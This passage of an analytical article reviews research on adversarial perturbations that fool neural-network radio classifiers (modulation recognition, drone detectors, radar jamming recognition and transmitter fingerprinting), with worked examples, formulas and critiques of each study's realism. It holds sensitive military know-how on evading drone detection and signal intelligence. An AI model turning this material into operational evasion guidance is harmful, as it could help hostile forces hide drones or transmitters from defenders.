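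Deep networks are too irregular for anyone to solve this exactly, so attackers approximate. The fast gradient sign method, which came from image recognition, starts with the gradient of the loss. For each of the 256 input numbers, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as that number increases. The method then moves every number by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

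δ = ε × sign(∇ₓL(f(θ, x), y))

This is the best small step when the limit applies to each number separately. When the limit applies to total power, the best small step follows the gradient itself, making larger changes where the gradient is larger. Sadeghi and Larsson used this second version.

Both versions treat the loss as linear, which is accurate only close to the original input. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one and scales the perturbation back whenever it exceeds the limit. *A Deep Ensemble-based Wireless Receiver Architecture for Mitigating Adversarial Attacks* (2021) describes the many-step attack as stronger than the one-step attack under the same power budget, but slower to compute. *Conformal Shield* (2024), a paper on detecting such attacks, also treats projected gradient descent as the stronger method.

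The usual measure of a perturbation's size is the signal-to-perturbation ratio, which is the signal's power divided by the perturbation's power, in decibels. A higher ratio means a weaker perturbation. Some papers instead report the ratio of the perturbation's power to the noise power. Subtracting that figure, in decibels, from the signal-to-noise ratio gives the signal-to-perturbation ratio. For example, if the signal is 10 dB above the noise and the perturbation is as strong as the noise, the signal-to-perturbation ratio is 10 dB.

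### Why many tiny changes add up

A toy classifier with only two labels, QPSK and 8PSK, shows why such weak perturbations can work. It multiplies each of the 256 numbers in a window by a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1, adds the results, and labels the window QPSK if the total is positive. Suppose a QPSK window with an average power of 1 per I/Q sample scores +1.

An attacker who knows the weights subtracts 0.05 from each number with a positive weight and adds 0.05 to each number with a negative weight. Each change lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, and all 256 together lower it by 1.28. The score falls from 1 to −0.28, so the label becomes 8PSK. The perturbation has a power of 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005 in each I/Q sample. This is 1/200 of the signal's power, so the signal-to-perturbation ratio is 23 dB.

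Suppose the attacker doesn't know the weights and picks the 256 signs by tossing a coin. Some changes lower the score and others raise it, so they mostly cancel. The sum of n random steps typically grows with the square root of n, so the score moves by about √256 × 0.005 = 0.08. It ends up near 0.92 or 1.08, and the label stays QPSK.

The two perturbations have the same power, but their effects differ because coordinated changes add up in proportion to the number of inputs, n, while random ones add up in proportion to √n. With 256 numbers, the coordinated perturbation is 16 times as effective, so random changes would have to be 16 times as large to move the score by 1.28. That would take 256 times the power, or 24 dB more. With the 2,048 numbers in a RadioML 2018.01A window, the coordinated perturbation would be about 45 times as effective.

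Receiver noise is random, so its effects on a classifier's output tend to cancel out. A classifier can therefore cope well with noise and still fail against a much weaker waveform designed to mislead it, which makes high accuracy on noisy signals weak evidence that it can resist attack.

A longer window doesn't necessarily make a classifier easier to fool, because it can also contain more evidence for the correct label. Flowers and colleagues tested this digitally with three versions of the same network, trained on windows of 128, 256 and 512 samples. The 512-sample version was the most accurate when the perturbation was extremely weak. The 256-sample version became more accurate than the 512-sample version once the signal-to-perturbation ratio dropped below 55 dB, and below 15 dB the 128-sample version was the most accurate and the 512-sample version the least. Lengthening the window to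 classify weak signals better may therefore make the system less accurate under attack.

### Digital tests on CNN2

Sadeghi and Larsson attacked CNN2 on the RadioML 2016.10A data. For each window, their software calculated how much power a perturbation would need to push the network towards each possible wrong label, then chose the perturbation that needed the least. When the perturbation was about as strong as the noise, CNN2 misclassified every window at all three signal-to-noise ratios in the main experiment. Perturbations ten or more times weaker than the noise still cut its accuracy considerably.

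This result is hard to apply to a real radio link. The RadioML windows contain noise, and the software computed each perturbation for one specific noisy window. In effect, the attacker knew the random noise inside the listener's receiver before transmitting, which no real transmitter could do. Flowers and colleagues similarly object that an attack below the noise level implicitly assumes access to the listener's own processing.

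In their digital test, Flowers and colleagues applied the fast gradient sign method to a similar network. At a signal-to-perturbation ratio of 10 dB, accuracy fell below that of random guessing among eleven modulations. Gaussian noise needed 8 dB more power, or about six times as much, to reduce accuracy as much. This advantage is large but much smaller than the 24 dB in the toy case. One likely reason is that strong noise also hides the differences between modulations, whereas in the toy case it only shifts a score randomly. Another is that the method's single step becomes less accurate as it gets longer.

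The wrong labels also tended to be similar to the right ones. In one example with binary phase-shift keying (BPSK), which uses two phases and carries one bit per symbol, the network changed its answer to another scheme built from points in the I/Q plane, not to one based on frequency shifts. An analyst who reads "8PSK" instead of "BPSK" may fail to demodulate the burst, but still knows that someone is sending digital data. A crew that wants its signal to look like a particular civilian system needs much more than a wrong modulation label.

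More power does not always help the attacker. A 16-QAM example, which combines several amplitudes and phases to carry four bits per symbol, fooled the network once the signal-to-perturbation ratio fell below 30 dB, while the BPSK example did so only below 15 dB. But at the strongest perturbations, the network mislabelled the 16-QAM example as 64-QAM by only a narrow margin, so the attack was closer to failing than at moderate power.

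### One perturbation for many bursts

An attacker who designs a perturbation for a specific window must know the window's contents beforehand. A separate transmitter does not know which symbols its partner is about to send. The sender does know, but may lack the time to compute a new perturbation for every window at ten million samples a second. A universal perturbation raises the classifier's loss across many different windows, so the attacker can compute it in advance and then only has to add it to the signal.

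Sadeghi and Larsson built their universal perturbation by computing the most harmful direction for each of a small set of windows, then using principal component analysis to find the single direction these had most in common. With 50 windows this took 0.3 seconds, compared with 20 to 30 seconds for an earlier method from image recognition. At a signal-to-perturbation ratio of 10 dB, the perturbation cut CNN2's accuracy by half, far more than noise of the same power did. A universal perturbation is weaker than a tailored one, but this digital result is more relevant to radio because the attacker does not need to know the listener's noise.

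An attacker who does not know when the listener's windows start can repeat a 128-sample perturbation without gaps. Every 128-sample window then contains the whole perturbation, starting at an arbitrary point and wrapping round. Sadeghi and Larsson simulated this by shifting their perturbation circularly by random amounts, and it did almost as much damage as before. CNN2's sliding filters probably help the attacker, because a pattern that disturbs them in one place is likely to disturb them in another.

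The shifted version was also a black-box attack. The researchers designed it on a surrogate network with a different structure from CNN2, and it worked about as well on CNN2 as a perturbation designed with full knowledge of that network. But both networks were trained on the same public dataset.

Tailored perturbations are much more sensitive to timing. Flowers and colleagues moved the listener's window by four samples, half the length of a symbol, in a simulated channel with a signal-to-perturbation ratio of 12 dB. This raised the classifier's accuracy by 20%. Frequency offsets of only 0.1% of the sampling rate also raised accuracy on the perturbed signals by about 10%, although the classifier had trained on offsets ten times as large and handled them well on clean signals. Listeners make small timing and frequency errors in ordinary operation, so they get some protection without a deliberate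 defence.

A sender can do better than a fully universal perturbation because it knows its own modulation. In *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks*, Sandler, Relich and colleagues (2022) prepared one perturbation per modulation, for the radio to load whenever it changes modulation. Their work had US Navy funding. The target classifier was deeper than CNN2 and was trained on RadioML 2018.01A. It labelled 82.5% of windows correctly at signal-to-noise ratios above 10 dB.

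In digital tests, the perturbations for single modulations did more damage than the fully universal one. At low power they even outperformed projected gradient descent, which designs a new perturbation for every window. A tailored attack could always reuse the perturbation for that modulation, so the search must have missed the best tailored perturbations. As a control, the researchers put the universal perturbation's values in random order. This shuffled version barely affected the classifier, so the damage came from the pattern, not the added power.

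Both types of precomputed perturbation pushed most windows towards a few wrong labels, chiefly one form of AM. An attacker could therefore use them to hide the true modulation but not to imitate a chosen one. An analyst might also notice if a busy military band suddenly seemed full of AM. Designers still test against universal perturbations, as in the 2025 study of a neural rejection system mentioned earlier.

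### Keeping the message readable

Because the sender's headquarters must still decode the message, the bit error rate sets a second limit on the attack. Restuccia, D'Oro and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized Wireless Adversarial Deep Learning*, write both limits into the optimisation. In a simplified form of their notation, the attacker's problem is:

minimise the average of f_y(z₁), …, f_y(z_S), subject to BER(z_s) ≤ BER_max for every s, and energy ≤ E_max

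Here z₁ to z_S are S successive windows as the listener receives them, f_y is the score for the correct label, and BER is the bit error rate. Averaging over many windows makes the perturbation reusable, much like a universal perturbation.

Restuccia and colleagues also describe a way to disguise a signal without adding a separate waveform. The sender passes the signal through a short digital filter, which replaces each sample with a weighted sum of itself and a few samples before it. Because the filter acts on the signal directly, the perturbation is always synchronized with it. They report that when the attacker has full knowledge of the target classifier, their attacks cut accuracy by a factor of up to three on a modulation dataset and on a set of 1,000 WiFi and aircraft transmitters.

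Flowers and colleagues measured what the disguise costs the sender. They used white-box perturbations made with the fast gradient sign method, and a simulated channel that added noise. The cost depended heavily on the modulation:

| Modulation | Signal-to-perturbation ratio | Effect on the listener | Cost to the sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | 8 dB | Nearly always wrong with clear reception; still right 20% of the time at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB | About 2 dB more power for the same bit error rate |
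| BPSK | 4 dB | Almost never right | About 4 dB more power |
| 8PSK | 8 dB or lower | Accuracy can fall below 20% | Bit errors even without noise, so the sender needs error correction |
| 16-QAM | 4 dB | Less benefit than sending a plain signal with the same bit error rate | About 16% of bits wrong even without noise |

For QPSK, the sender had to use 4 dB more power to push the classifier's accuracy below 20% without losing more bits. The pattern depends on how far apart the constellation points are. BPSK has two widely spaced points, so a perturbation can move the samples a long way before the friendly receiver mistakes one point for the other. 16-QAM fits sixteen points into the same space, which leaves little room for such movement. A crew that wants to disguise its signal this way may therefore have to send data more slowly.

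Error-correcting codes can reduce this trade-off. They add redundant bits that let the friendly receiver repair some errors, and Adesina and colleagues list them among the ways to maintain communication under such an attack. The redundant bits take up part of the transmission, so the crew must again send data more slowly or use a longer burst.

Extra power makes a transmission easier to detect, a military risk that the bit error rate doesn't measure. An increase of 2 dB is about 60% more power, and in open space it lets a listener detect the burst from about a quarter further away. The listener can take a bearing on the burst without knowing its modulation. A crew who fear artillery more than interception might therefore do better to send an unaltered burst at lower power.

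The perturbation may also be visible to a person. A BPSK signal can lie entirely on the I axis, leaving Q near zero. In one of Flowers and colleagues' examples, the perturbation appeared in Q as an obvious series of square steps. Adesina and colleagues cite work on perturbations that preserve the shape of the signal's spectrum, which should make them less noticeable.

Noise at the eavesdropper's receiver often weakens the attack. In one BPSK example with a signal-to-perturbation ratio of 10 dB, noise with half the power of the perturbation restored the correct label on average. It did not for the QPSK, 8PSK and 16-QAM examples, but across larger samples noise reduced the attack's success for three of the four modulations. Flowers and colleagues conclude that the method works best when the eavesdropper receives the signal clearly. Against a distant eavesdropper, transmitting at lower power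 or with a directional antenna may work better.

### When the channel changes the perturbation

The self-protect and cover attacks described earlier differ in how the channel acts on them. If h is the effect of the channel on amplitude and phase, and n is noise, the listener receives:

- from the sender alone: r = h(x + δ) + n
- with a separate transmitter: r = h₁x + h₂δ + n

A shared channel h keeps the perturbation in step with the signal, whereas separate channels h₁ and h₂ can put it out of step.

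In the toy classifier, a perturbation that arrives rotated by an angle φ from the intended phase lowers the score by 1.28 × cos φ. At 90° it has no effect, and at 180° it raises the score, which helps the listener. The attacker has to lower the score by more than 1 to change the label, so the perturbation must arrive within about 39° of the intended phase. An attack that always works on this window at the intended phase would succeed about 21% of the time at a random phase.

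Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, studied attacks on CNN2 in a simulated channel with random fading. Perturbations designed without accounting for the channel, as in Sadeghi and Larsson's paper, had almost no effect when they were weak compared with the noise. The US Army Research Office supported this work.

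The attacker can undo the channel in advance by dividing the perturbation by h₂, which restores the right shape but wastes power. Suppose the channel passes one sample at full strength and weakens the next to a tenth of its amplitude. To deliver both equally, the attacker must send the weakened sample at ten times the amplitude of the other, which takes 99% of the power. Kim and colleagues got better results by multiplying the perturbation by the complex conjugate of h₂, which corrects the phase and puts more power where the channel is strong.

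This requires the attacker to know the channel exactly. When they know only what sort of channel to expect, they can look for a perturbation that works across many possible channels. The general method is expectation over transformations:

maximise E[L(f(θ, x + t(δ)), y)] over δ, subject to ‖δ‖² ≤ P

Here t is one random combination of delay, phase shift, fading and other changes, and E is the average over many such combinations and many signal windows. In practice, software draws a limited number of random combinations, averages the loss over them and adjusts δ to raise that average. If the sender makes the perturbation, t also acts on the signal, so t(x + δ) replaces x + t(δ).

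The method cannot overcome every uncertainty. In the toy classifier, shifting a perturbation to the opposite phase reverses its effect on the score, so its average effect over all phases is zero. A deep network is nonlinear, so a single perturbation may do harm at many phases, though usually less than one designed for a known phase.

In a related approach, Kim and colleagues generated many random channels, designed a perturbation for each and took the direction that these perturbations had most in common. This attack was weaker than one designed with exact knowledge of the channel. They also found that knowing the channel helped an attacker more than knowing the signal. A universal perturbation built from 40 earlier signals and the exact channel was more effective than perturbations built by an attacker who knew the current signal but only the general type of channel.

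Attacks transferred much less reliably than in Sadeghi and Larsson's digital test. A surrogate with the same design as the target but different training data gave an attack about as good as one with limited channel knowledge. When the surrogate had one additional layer, the attack did little better than one that ignored the channel, even at high power. The two studies differ in several ways, so the channel may not be the only reason, but a perturbation that transfers well when applied digitally may transfer less well when sent by radio.

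A perturbation designed for one receiver also had no effect on a second receiver with a different channel. Kim and colleagues could fool both with a single transmission, but only by designing it for both channels together. An army that listens from several sites is therefore harder for a covering transmitter to fool.

The simulation may exaggerate the difficulty of the attack because it gives each of the 128 samples its own fading value. At a million samples a second, the window lasts 128 microseconds, and a real 300 MHz channel between slow vehicles would hardly change in that time. It would therefore rotate the whole perturbation by about the same amount instead of scrambling it sample by sample. The simulation may also understate the difficulty, because the researchers assumed that the perturbation arrives exactly in step with the signal, which would be hard to arrange with two separate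 vehicles.

### Tests with real radios

Sandler and colleagues did transmit their perturbations, which still worked after transmission. They used two software-defined radios at 5 GHz, between 4 and 16 feet (1.2 and 4.9 metres) apart, with one further test at 16 feet without a direct line of sight. They sent only signals that started out with very little noise. The classifier did somewhat worse on received signals than on the original files, by 5.4% for clean signals and 3.7% for perturbed ones, probably because it had trained only on simulated data. Distance made a further difference of less than 1%, although the received signal weakened by 11.8 dB.

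The researchers credit this partly to a design change. They applied random phase shifts to the signals while computing the universal perturbation, and found this crucial for success over a physical channel. The technique is a simple form of averaging over transformations.

They also checked whether a friendly receiver could still read the message, using a second set of signals whose bits they knew. At a signal-to-perturbation ratio of 14 dB, the perturbation raised the bit error rate by less than one percentage point compared with noise of the same power. This comparison understates how much the perturbation increases bit errors, because the sender's alternative is to add nothing. The test receiver also found the timing and phase by comparing the received signal with a perfect copy of the transmitted one, which a headquarters would not have.

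In a final experiment, one radio sent the perturbation while the other sent and received the ordinary signal through separate antennas, with a random delay between the two transmissions. The attack was only moderately weaker, which supports the idea that one well-equipped vehicle or drone could send perturbations on behalf of others. In the paper's earlier digital tests, however, enough noise at the receiver eliminated the effect of the precomputed perturbations.

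These are good demonstrations of the principle, but the laboratory removed much of what makes such attacks difficult in the field. A cable synchronised the two radios' clocks, which eliminated the frequency drift that weakened the attacks in Flowers and colleagues' simulation. The radios were a few metres apart, while the listener in the earlier example is kilometres away and receives a faint signal among many others. The researchers also designed the perturbations with full knowledge of the target network. The experiment did not test the attacks without the cable, at long range or against an unknown classifier, and an enemy would face all three conditions at once.

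A later hardware platform called RAFA dealt with the missing synchronisation. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Practical Vulnerabilities of Machine Learning-based Wireless Systems*, call it the first hardware-implemented attack on machine learning in wireless systems. Sandler and colleagues had transmitted perturbations a year earlier, so the claim holds only for attackers who share no clock with the target devices and do not coordinate with them.

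RAFA's main target was a network that helps a base station with several antennas predict the channel to a user's device. It did not attack a modulation classifier. The test took place in a 10 by 7 metre laboratory, with a four-antenna WiFi router as the base station, a user's device in 16 positions and a single-antenna attacker. The attacker's software averaged the loss over random delays and phase shifts, as in the formula above, and included the attacker's measured channel to the router.

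A perturbation with less than 5% of the user's average power (a signal-to-perturbation ratio above 13 dB) reduced the quality of the predicted channel by about 4 dB on average. The researchers calculate that this would cut the user's data rate by about 27%. A universal perturbation that ignored the radio effects did only about half as much damage, no more than random noise. This is the clearest hardware evidence that a perturbation that works on a signal file can lose its advantage over noise when transmitted, and that averaging over the expected changes when designing it can restore some of that advantage.

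The effect is modest, though. The network became less accurate but did not fail. In simulation, an attacker who knew the exact input caused a drop of 11 dB, compared with 7.8 dB for RAFA at the same larger budget. A simulated attack on a second system, which locates devices by their signals, added 0.71 metres to a median error of 1.04 metres. Neither result can be converted directly into a rate of wrong labels for a signal intelligence receiver.

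RAFA also relied on transmissions from its target, which such a receiver would not make. A WiFi router regularly transmits beacons, and a radio path behaves almost identically in both directions, so the attacker could learn its channel to the router by listening. Computing a perturbation for that channel then took about 13 seconds on an inexpensive graphics processor. In that time a truck at 36 km/h covers 130 metres, or 130 wavelengths at 300 MHz, and the channel changes long before the computation finishes. Faster processors would shorten the delay, but the attacker still could not measure the channel to a receiver that never transmits. Liu and colleagues' attack on the prediction network lost about 60% of its effect when they removed the channel measurement.

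## Attacks on drone detection, radar recognition and transmitter identification

Most of the experiments described so far attacked modulation classifiers, but knowing a signal's modulation is rarely enough for military users. Air base defenders need to know whether a drone is coming, aircrews need to know which radar is tracking them, and analysts need to know which radio belongs to a brigade headquarters. Researchers have attacked neural networks built for each of these tasks. They have tested an attack on drone detectors over the air in an office, but in the main studies of radar recognition and transmitter identification, they added the perturbations only in software.

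### Drone detectors that work on pictures

Some drone detectors convert radio samples into a spectrogram, an image with time along one axis, frequency along the other and brightness showing power. They then search it with object-detection software made for photographs. Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues attacked detectors of this type in *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors*. Their receiver covers 100 MHz around 2.45 GHz, a band that many small drones share with WiFi. Each spectrogram shows the power at 1,024 frequencies for 1,024 successive moments and covers about 8.5 milliseconds. A drone's transmissions appear as bright patches. The software draws a box around each patch and scores it for each drone type it was trained to recognise.

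Most earlier attacks on such pictures changed the pixels or other computed features, which a transmitter cannot do directly. Gazit and colleagues instead designed a waveform, using software that calculated how changes to each I/Q sample would alter the picture and then the scores. The resulting universal perturbation lowers the scores for one drone type while changing those for other drones as little as possible. A crew would suspect a fault if its display suddenly went blank, but might not notice one missing drone among several. The waveform repeats continuously, so the attacker does not need to time it.

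The researchers recorded signals from four drone models and trained five detectors: four versions of YOLO (a fast, widely used object detector) and the older Faster R-CNN. They limited the perturbation to a tenth of the drone signal's power, a signal-to-perturbation ratio of 10 dB.

They began with digital tests scored by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines missed and false detections over all score thresholds. For one drone, the Mavic 2 Zoom, the detectors scored between 0.90 and 0.98 without an attack. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector cut this to 0.08 or less, and one limited to surrogates of other designs cut it to between 0.33 and 0.64. Random noise of the same power changed the scores by no more than 0.01, so the damage came from the pattern of the waveform. Results for the other drones varied more than the researchers implied by calling them typically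 similar. The Mavic Pro still scored 0.90 and 0.92 on two of the five detectors.

In the radio test, a separate transmitter sent the perturbation while the drones were switched on. The researchers designed the perturbation using surrogate versions of all five detectors, trained on a different part of the same recordings. The attacker therefore knew the possible designs but not the learned parameters. The table shows the share of the Mavic 2 Zoom's signals that each detector missed, first without the perturbation and then with it.

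| Detector | 3 metres | 5 metres | 7 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 1.7% → 100% | 0.9% → 100% | 3.0% → 100% |
| YOLOv8 | 1.0% → 100% | 0.2% → 100% | 1.3% → 99.5% |
| YOLOv9 | 0.7% → 71.5% | 5.2% → 100% | 9.6% → 100% |
| YOLOv11 | 0.4% → 100% | 1.7% → 100% | 3.0% → 100% |
| Faster R-CNN | 3.9% → 90.3% | 2.9% → 90.7% | 7.6% → 87.5% |

In 11 of the 15 cases, the detector missed at least 99% of the signals. It missed at most 18.3% of the other drones' signals under attack, compared with at most 14.7% without an attack.

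Oddly, the attack looks stronger by radio than in the digital test, where the same type of perturbation left an average precision of 0.23 to 0.54. Part of the gap is probably due to the tests using different measures. The radio test counted a signal as missed if its score fell below 0.4, whereas average precision also takes account of detections at lower thresholds. A signal whose score dropped from 0.9 to 0.3 would count as missed in the radio test, although an operator could still find it by lowering the threshold and accepting more false alarms. The radio test also did not compare the perturbation with ordinary noise of the same power. The digital comparison makes it likely that the perturbation's pattern, and not just its power, caused the missed detections by radio too, but the radio test cannot confirm this.

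The perturbation adds power to the band and leaves the drone's signal on the air, so a simple energy detector would still register a transmission. DroneShield claims that RfAI-3 reports every emission before looking for a match. A system that works this way might therefore show an unknown emitter where these five detectors show nothing.

### How range affects the attack

The drones were 3, 5 and 7 metres from the antenna. In open space, moving from 3 to 7 metres lowers the received power by about 7 dB, and moving from 7 metres to a kilometre lowers it by another 43 dB. The researchers also adjusted the transmitter until the perturbation reached the receiver at the level used in the digital tests. An attacker could not measure that level at the defender's antenna.

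An enemy could avoid the problem by mounting the transmitter on the drone. Both signals would then weaken equally with distance, so the ratio between them would stay at 10 dB. But the perturbation has only a tenth of the power, so in open space it falls to the receiver's noise level at about a third (1/√10) of the distance at which the drone's signal does. If the drone's signal equals the noise at 3 kilometres, the perturbation does so at about 950 metres. A detector might therefore find the drone far away, where a warning is most useful, and lose it as it came closer. The change would be gradual, because a network combines many samples and a perturbation below the noise can keep some of its effect.

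If the transmitter is on the ground, the ratio of the drone's signal to the attack signal changes as the drone moves. Suppose the ratio is 10 dB when the drone and transmitter are both 1 kilometre from the receiver. If the drone moves in to 500 metres, its signal gains 6 dB, the ratio rises to 16 dB and the attack weakens. If the drone moves out to 2 kilometres, the ratio falls to 4 dB and the attack becomes stronger but easier to notice. Gazit and colleagues tested three distances but do not give their transmitter's position, so it is unclear which of these cases they measured.

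The trial left out most of what a drone does in flight. The drones idled in place, and the target kept to one preset channel, so the perturbation never had to follow a change of frequency. The other three drones chose their own channels. The researchers describe the results as a proof of concept and list the office setting, the idling drones and the fixed distances as limits. Even so, this is the strongest radio evidence so far that a detector with a direct military use can be attacked, because the attack needed no shared clock and no access to the detector's parameters.

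### Radar pulses as pictures

Receivers can also identify radars from time-frequency images. A chirp, a pulse whose frequency rises steadily, appears as a sloping line. A Costas pulse jumps between frequencies in a set order and appears as scattered short bars. A Barker pulse stays at one frequency but flips its phase at set moments, so it appears as a horizontal band with slight disturbances at the flips.

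Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Concealed Electronic Countermeasures of Radar Signal with Adversarial Examples*, used simulated versions of these three waveforms. Their target was a form of ELINT, as they took the side of a radar operator who wants an enemy receiver to misidentify the pulse. They wanted a change too small for an analyst to see, because conventional jamming would swamp the receiver with power and reveal the interference.

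The first method altered the picture that the software draws from the signal, but the result could not be turned back into a radio signal because the picture records power and discards phase. The second method altered the values from which the software draws the picture. These values include phase, so an inverse calculation gives a waveform that a radar could in principle transmit.

The researchers designed perturbations on five networks and tested them on four others, reporting an average black-box success rate of over 60%. Their detailed results average about 63% for the altered pictures and 59% for the waveforms. But about half of the 40 individual rates are within one percentage point of 66.7%. If the three waveforms are equally common, a classifier that gave every pulse the same label would have exactly this error rate. The perturbations may often have pushed all pulses towards one answer,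 and the receiver would then still have identified one of the three radars correctly.

The 2023 paper was an early step, and its results are weak evidence of how the attack would perform against a real receiver. The researchers limited the perturbation by how much it changed pixel values, a measure that cannot be converted into a signal-to-perturbation ratio. They did not pass the altered pulses through a simulated channel or a transmitter, or check whether a radar could still find targets with them.

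### Why matched filtering matters

A radar finds faint echoes by comparing what it receives with a copy of the pulse it sent. This operation is matched filtering:

y[n] = Σₖ x[k] × s*[k − n]

Here x is the received signal, s is the copy of the pulse, n is a trial delay, and the star reverses the sign of the phase of each sample in the copy. When n equals the delay of a real echo, the phases cancel within each product, so all the products add up. At other delays, the products mostly cancel one another. As in the toy classifier, a sum of coordinated terms grows much faster than a sum of random ones.

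A chirp that lasts 20 microseconds and sweeps through 10 MHz produces a raw echo smeared over 3 kilometres of range. Matched filtering compresses the echo to about a tenth of a microsecond, or 15 metres, and raises its peak relative to the noise by a factor of about 200 (23 dB). A perturbation that does not resemble the pulse is not boosted in this way, and it spreads out and raises the background.

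If the classifier works on the filtered signal, the filter may have weakened the perturbation by 23 dB relative to the echo. An attacker who is jamming the radar with false echoes must also make sure that these still produce sharp peaks after the filter, because without them the jamming fails even if the perturbation fools the classifier.

### The 2026 attack on jamming recognition

In *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity*, Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026) at China's National University of Defense Technology targeted a radar that recognises when it is being jammed. A jammer can record the radar's pulse and send back delayed copies, which look like extra aircraft. A network in the radar classifies the type of jamming from the incoming I/Q samples. The researchers added a perturbation to the jamming so that the network would classify it as the wrong type.

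Because real engagement data are classified, they simulated ten types of jamming and trained nine networks on the simulated signals. Four were convolutional networks, like CNN2. Three were recurrent networks, which process samples in order and carry a memory forward, and one of these also had convolutional layers. The other two were transformers, which compare all parts of the signal with one another. Designing a perturbation on each network and trying it on the other eight gives 72 pairs.

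The perturbations succeeded on an average of 67.01% of signals across these pairs, compared with 56.65% for the best earlier method, so the reported gain of 10.36% is in percentage points. The researchers averaged over random delays, phase shifts and noise, as in the expectation method described earlier. They also split each signal at random points and distorted the pieces separately, so that the perturbation depended less on long patterns specific to one surrogate. Without splitting, the average success rate was 47%.

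The attacks' success depended strongly on the type of network. Perturbations designed on convolutional networks fooled recurrent networks 77% of the time but transformers only 53% of the time. Those designed on recurrent networks fooled transformers 43% of the time. An attacker who guesses the wrong type of network therefore loses much of the attack's effectiveness, which gives the radar's owner a reason to keep the network's design secret.

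The nine networks classified more than 98% of the unaltered signals correctly, and six of them made no errors. This suggests that the simulated signals are much easier to tell apart than real ones. The paper describes only one dataset, with no separate recordings for the attacker. The attack is therefore grey-box under the stricter of the two definitions given earlier, since a real jammer would have to guess what data the radar's designers had trained on.

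The researchers then passed one altered example, a group of false targets, through a simulated matched filter. The highest peak lost no measurable power, but the background rose by 5.8 dB, nearly a factor of four. They consider this minor, but it could hide the weaker false targets, because radars commonly raise their detection threshold in step with the surrounding background. The test did not include a detector. It also did not show whether the perturbation would fool a classifier placed after the filter, since all nine networks take unfiltered samples.

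In a further test, the researchers selected 256 examples on which the attack already worked and found that shifting the signal in time or rotating its phase did not weaken the attack at all. Selecting the examples this way makes the result weaker evidence that the attack is robust. The researchers acknowledge that the method is too slow for combat and that they have not modelled reflections or used radio hardware. Computing one perturbation took 0.8 seconds, 40,000 times the length of the pulse. A jammer could prepare perturbations in advance for a known pulse, but this would be difficult against a radar that changes its waveform often.

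Intelligence receivers may feed I/Q samples to the same families of network, so perturbations probably transfer between possible receiver designs in a similar way. The matched-filter result does not carry over, because an unfamiliar radar's pulse is not known in advance. An intelligence receiver therefore cannot filter for it and gets none of the 23 dB advantage.

A radar that disguises its own signal also has an easier task than a jammer. It can use the altered pulse as the reference copy in its filter, so it should lose little sensitivity, though the altered shape may create more false peaks at nearby ranges. The hardware may be a greater obstacle, because high-power radar amplifiers often run at full output and reproduce small changes in amplitude poorly. Neither of the two radar studies tested a transmitter.

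### Recognising one radio among many

Transmitter identification also began with radar. Aziz, Huso and colleagues (2026) reviewed 276 papers in *The Chronicles of Radio Frequency Fingerprinting* and traced the published idea to Lawrence Langley in 1993. Frequency and pulse interval alone often cannot identify an individual radar, so Langley turned to small unintended variations within each pulse. Over the next decade, researchers concentrated on the moment a transmitter switches on, which is so short that it is hard to record and requires fast sampling. In 2008, researchers instead identified individual WiFi cards from ordinary transmissions. From 2018, neural networks replaced most hand-made features.

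The features that identify a transmitter are tiny. Suppose the circuit that produces I amplifies 1% more than the one that produces Q. The four QPSK points then form a slightly wide rectangle instead of a square. Each point moves by only 0.007, and neighbouring points are 1.41 apart, so the friendly receiver still decodes the message. This error is about 43 dB weaker than the signal. A perturbation 40 dB below the signal is therefore stronger than the fingerprint, although it would be far too weak to hide the difference between QPSK and 8PSK from a person.

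Reflections along the radio path usually distort the signal much more than the transmitter's own flaws do. A network may therefore learn to recognise the room or road where the recordings were made. Aziz and colleagues warn that high accuracy does not prove that a network has learned stable features of the transmitter, because the channel, the receiver and the recording session may all have contributed to that accuracy. If the radio moves to another valley, the network may fail to recognise it even without an attack. The same effect hampers an impersonator, because the imitation signal arrives by a different path from the real one.

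Impersonating a radio can be simple. *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) considers an outsider with ordinary equipment who can only listen and transmit. The outsider may replay a recording of a legitimate radio or send signals in the same format from their own transmitter. A replay contains the original radio's flaws but adds distortions from the recorder, the second transmitter and two radio paths. A signal from the attacker's own transmitter contains none of the original's flaws, so a fingerprinting model that accepts it is relying on something other than the hardware. Both attacks target systems that check a claimed identity to control network access. An analyst who tracks a headquarters by its radio faces a similar problem but can also check whether the radio's position and pattern of use are plausible.

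Researchers worried about forged fingerprints before neural networks became dominant in the field. Aziz and colleagues cite an earlier study of users who distort their own signals to fake a fingerprint. *Replicating the Signature* (2026) is about impersonating a chosen device and cites several other impersonation attacks from 2025.

### The 81.7% result and its conditions

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, give the most detailed figures for perturbations against transmitter identification. They recorded 20 transmitters that use LoRa, a low-power radio standard for sensors and similar devices, from two metres away in an office with a clear line of sight. The networks used spectrograms processed to remove channel effects and correctly identified more than 92% of transmissions on different days.

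The main result is a success rate of 81.7% for an attacker with almost no prior knowledge. The attacker trained a recurrent surrogate network on ten devices, while the victim trained a convolutional network on ten others, with recordings made months apart. The attacker used a single universal perturbation and applied it only after each transmission had started, to allow for the time needed to detect the signal and respond. The signal-to-perturbation ratio was 18 dB, and noise of the same power caused errors in only about 0.4% of cases.

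This attacker still knew a good deal about the victim's system. All ten of the victim's devices and five of the attacker's were LoPy4 boards, and both sides used the same radio settings and the same type of spectrogram. The 81.7% comes from one pair of networks, and the paper's conclusion gives 80.5% for what seems to be the same test.

The researchers added the perturbation directly to the finished spectrogram at the network's input, which no outside transmitter can do. The spectrogram of two signals received together is not simply the sum of their separate spectrograms, so an attacker would first have to find a waveform that produces the required change. The 18 dB figure measures the size of the change in the spectrogram, not the power an attacker would need to transmit.

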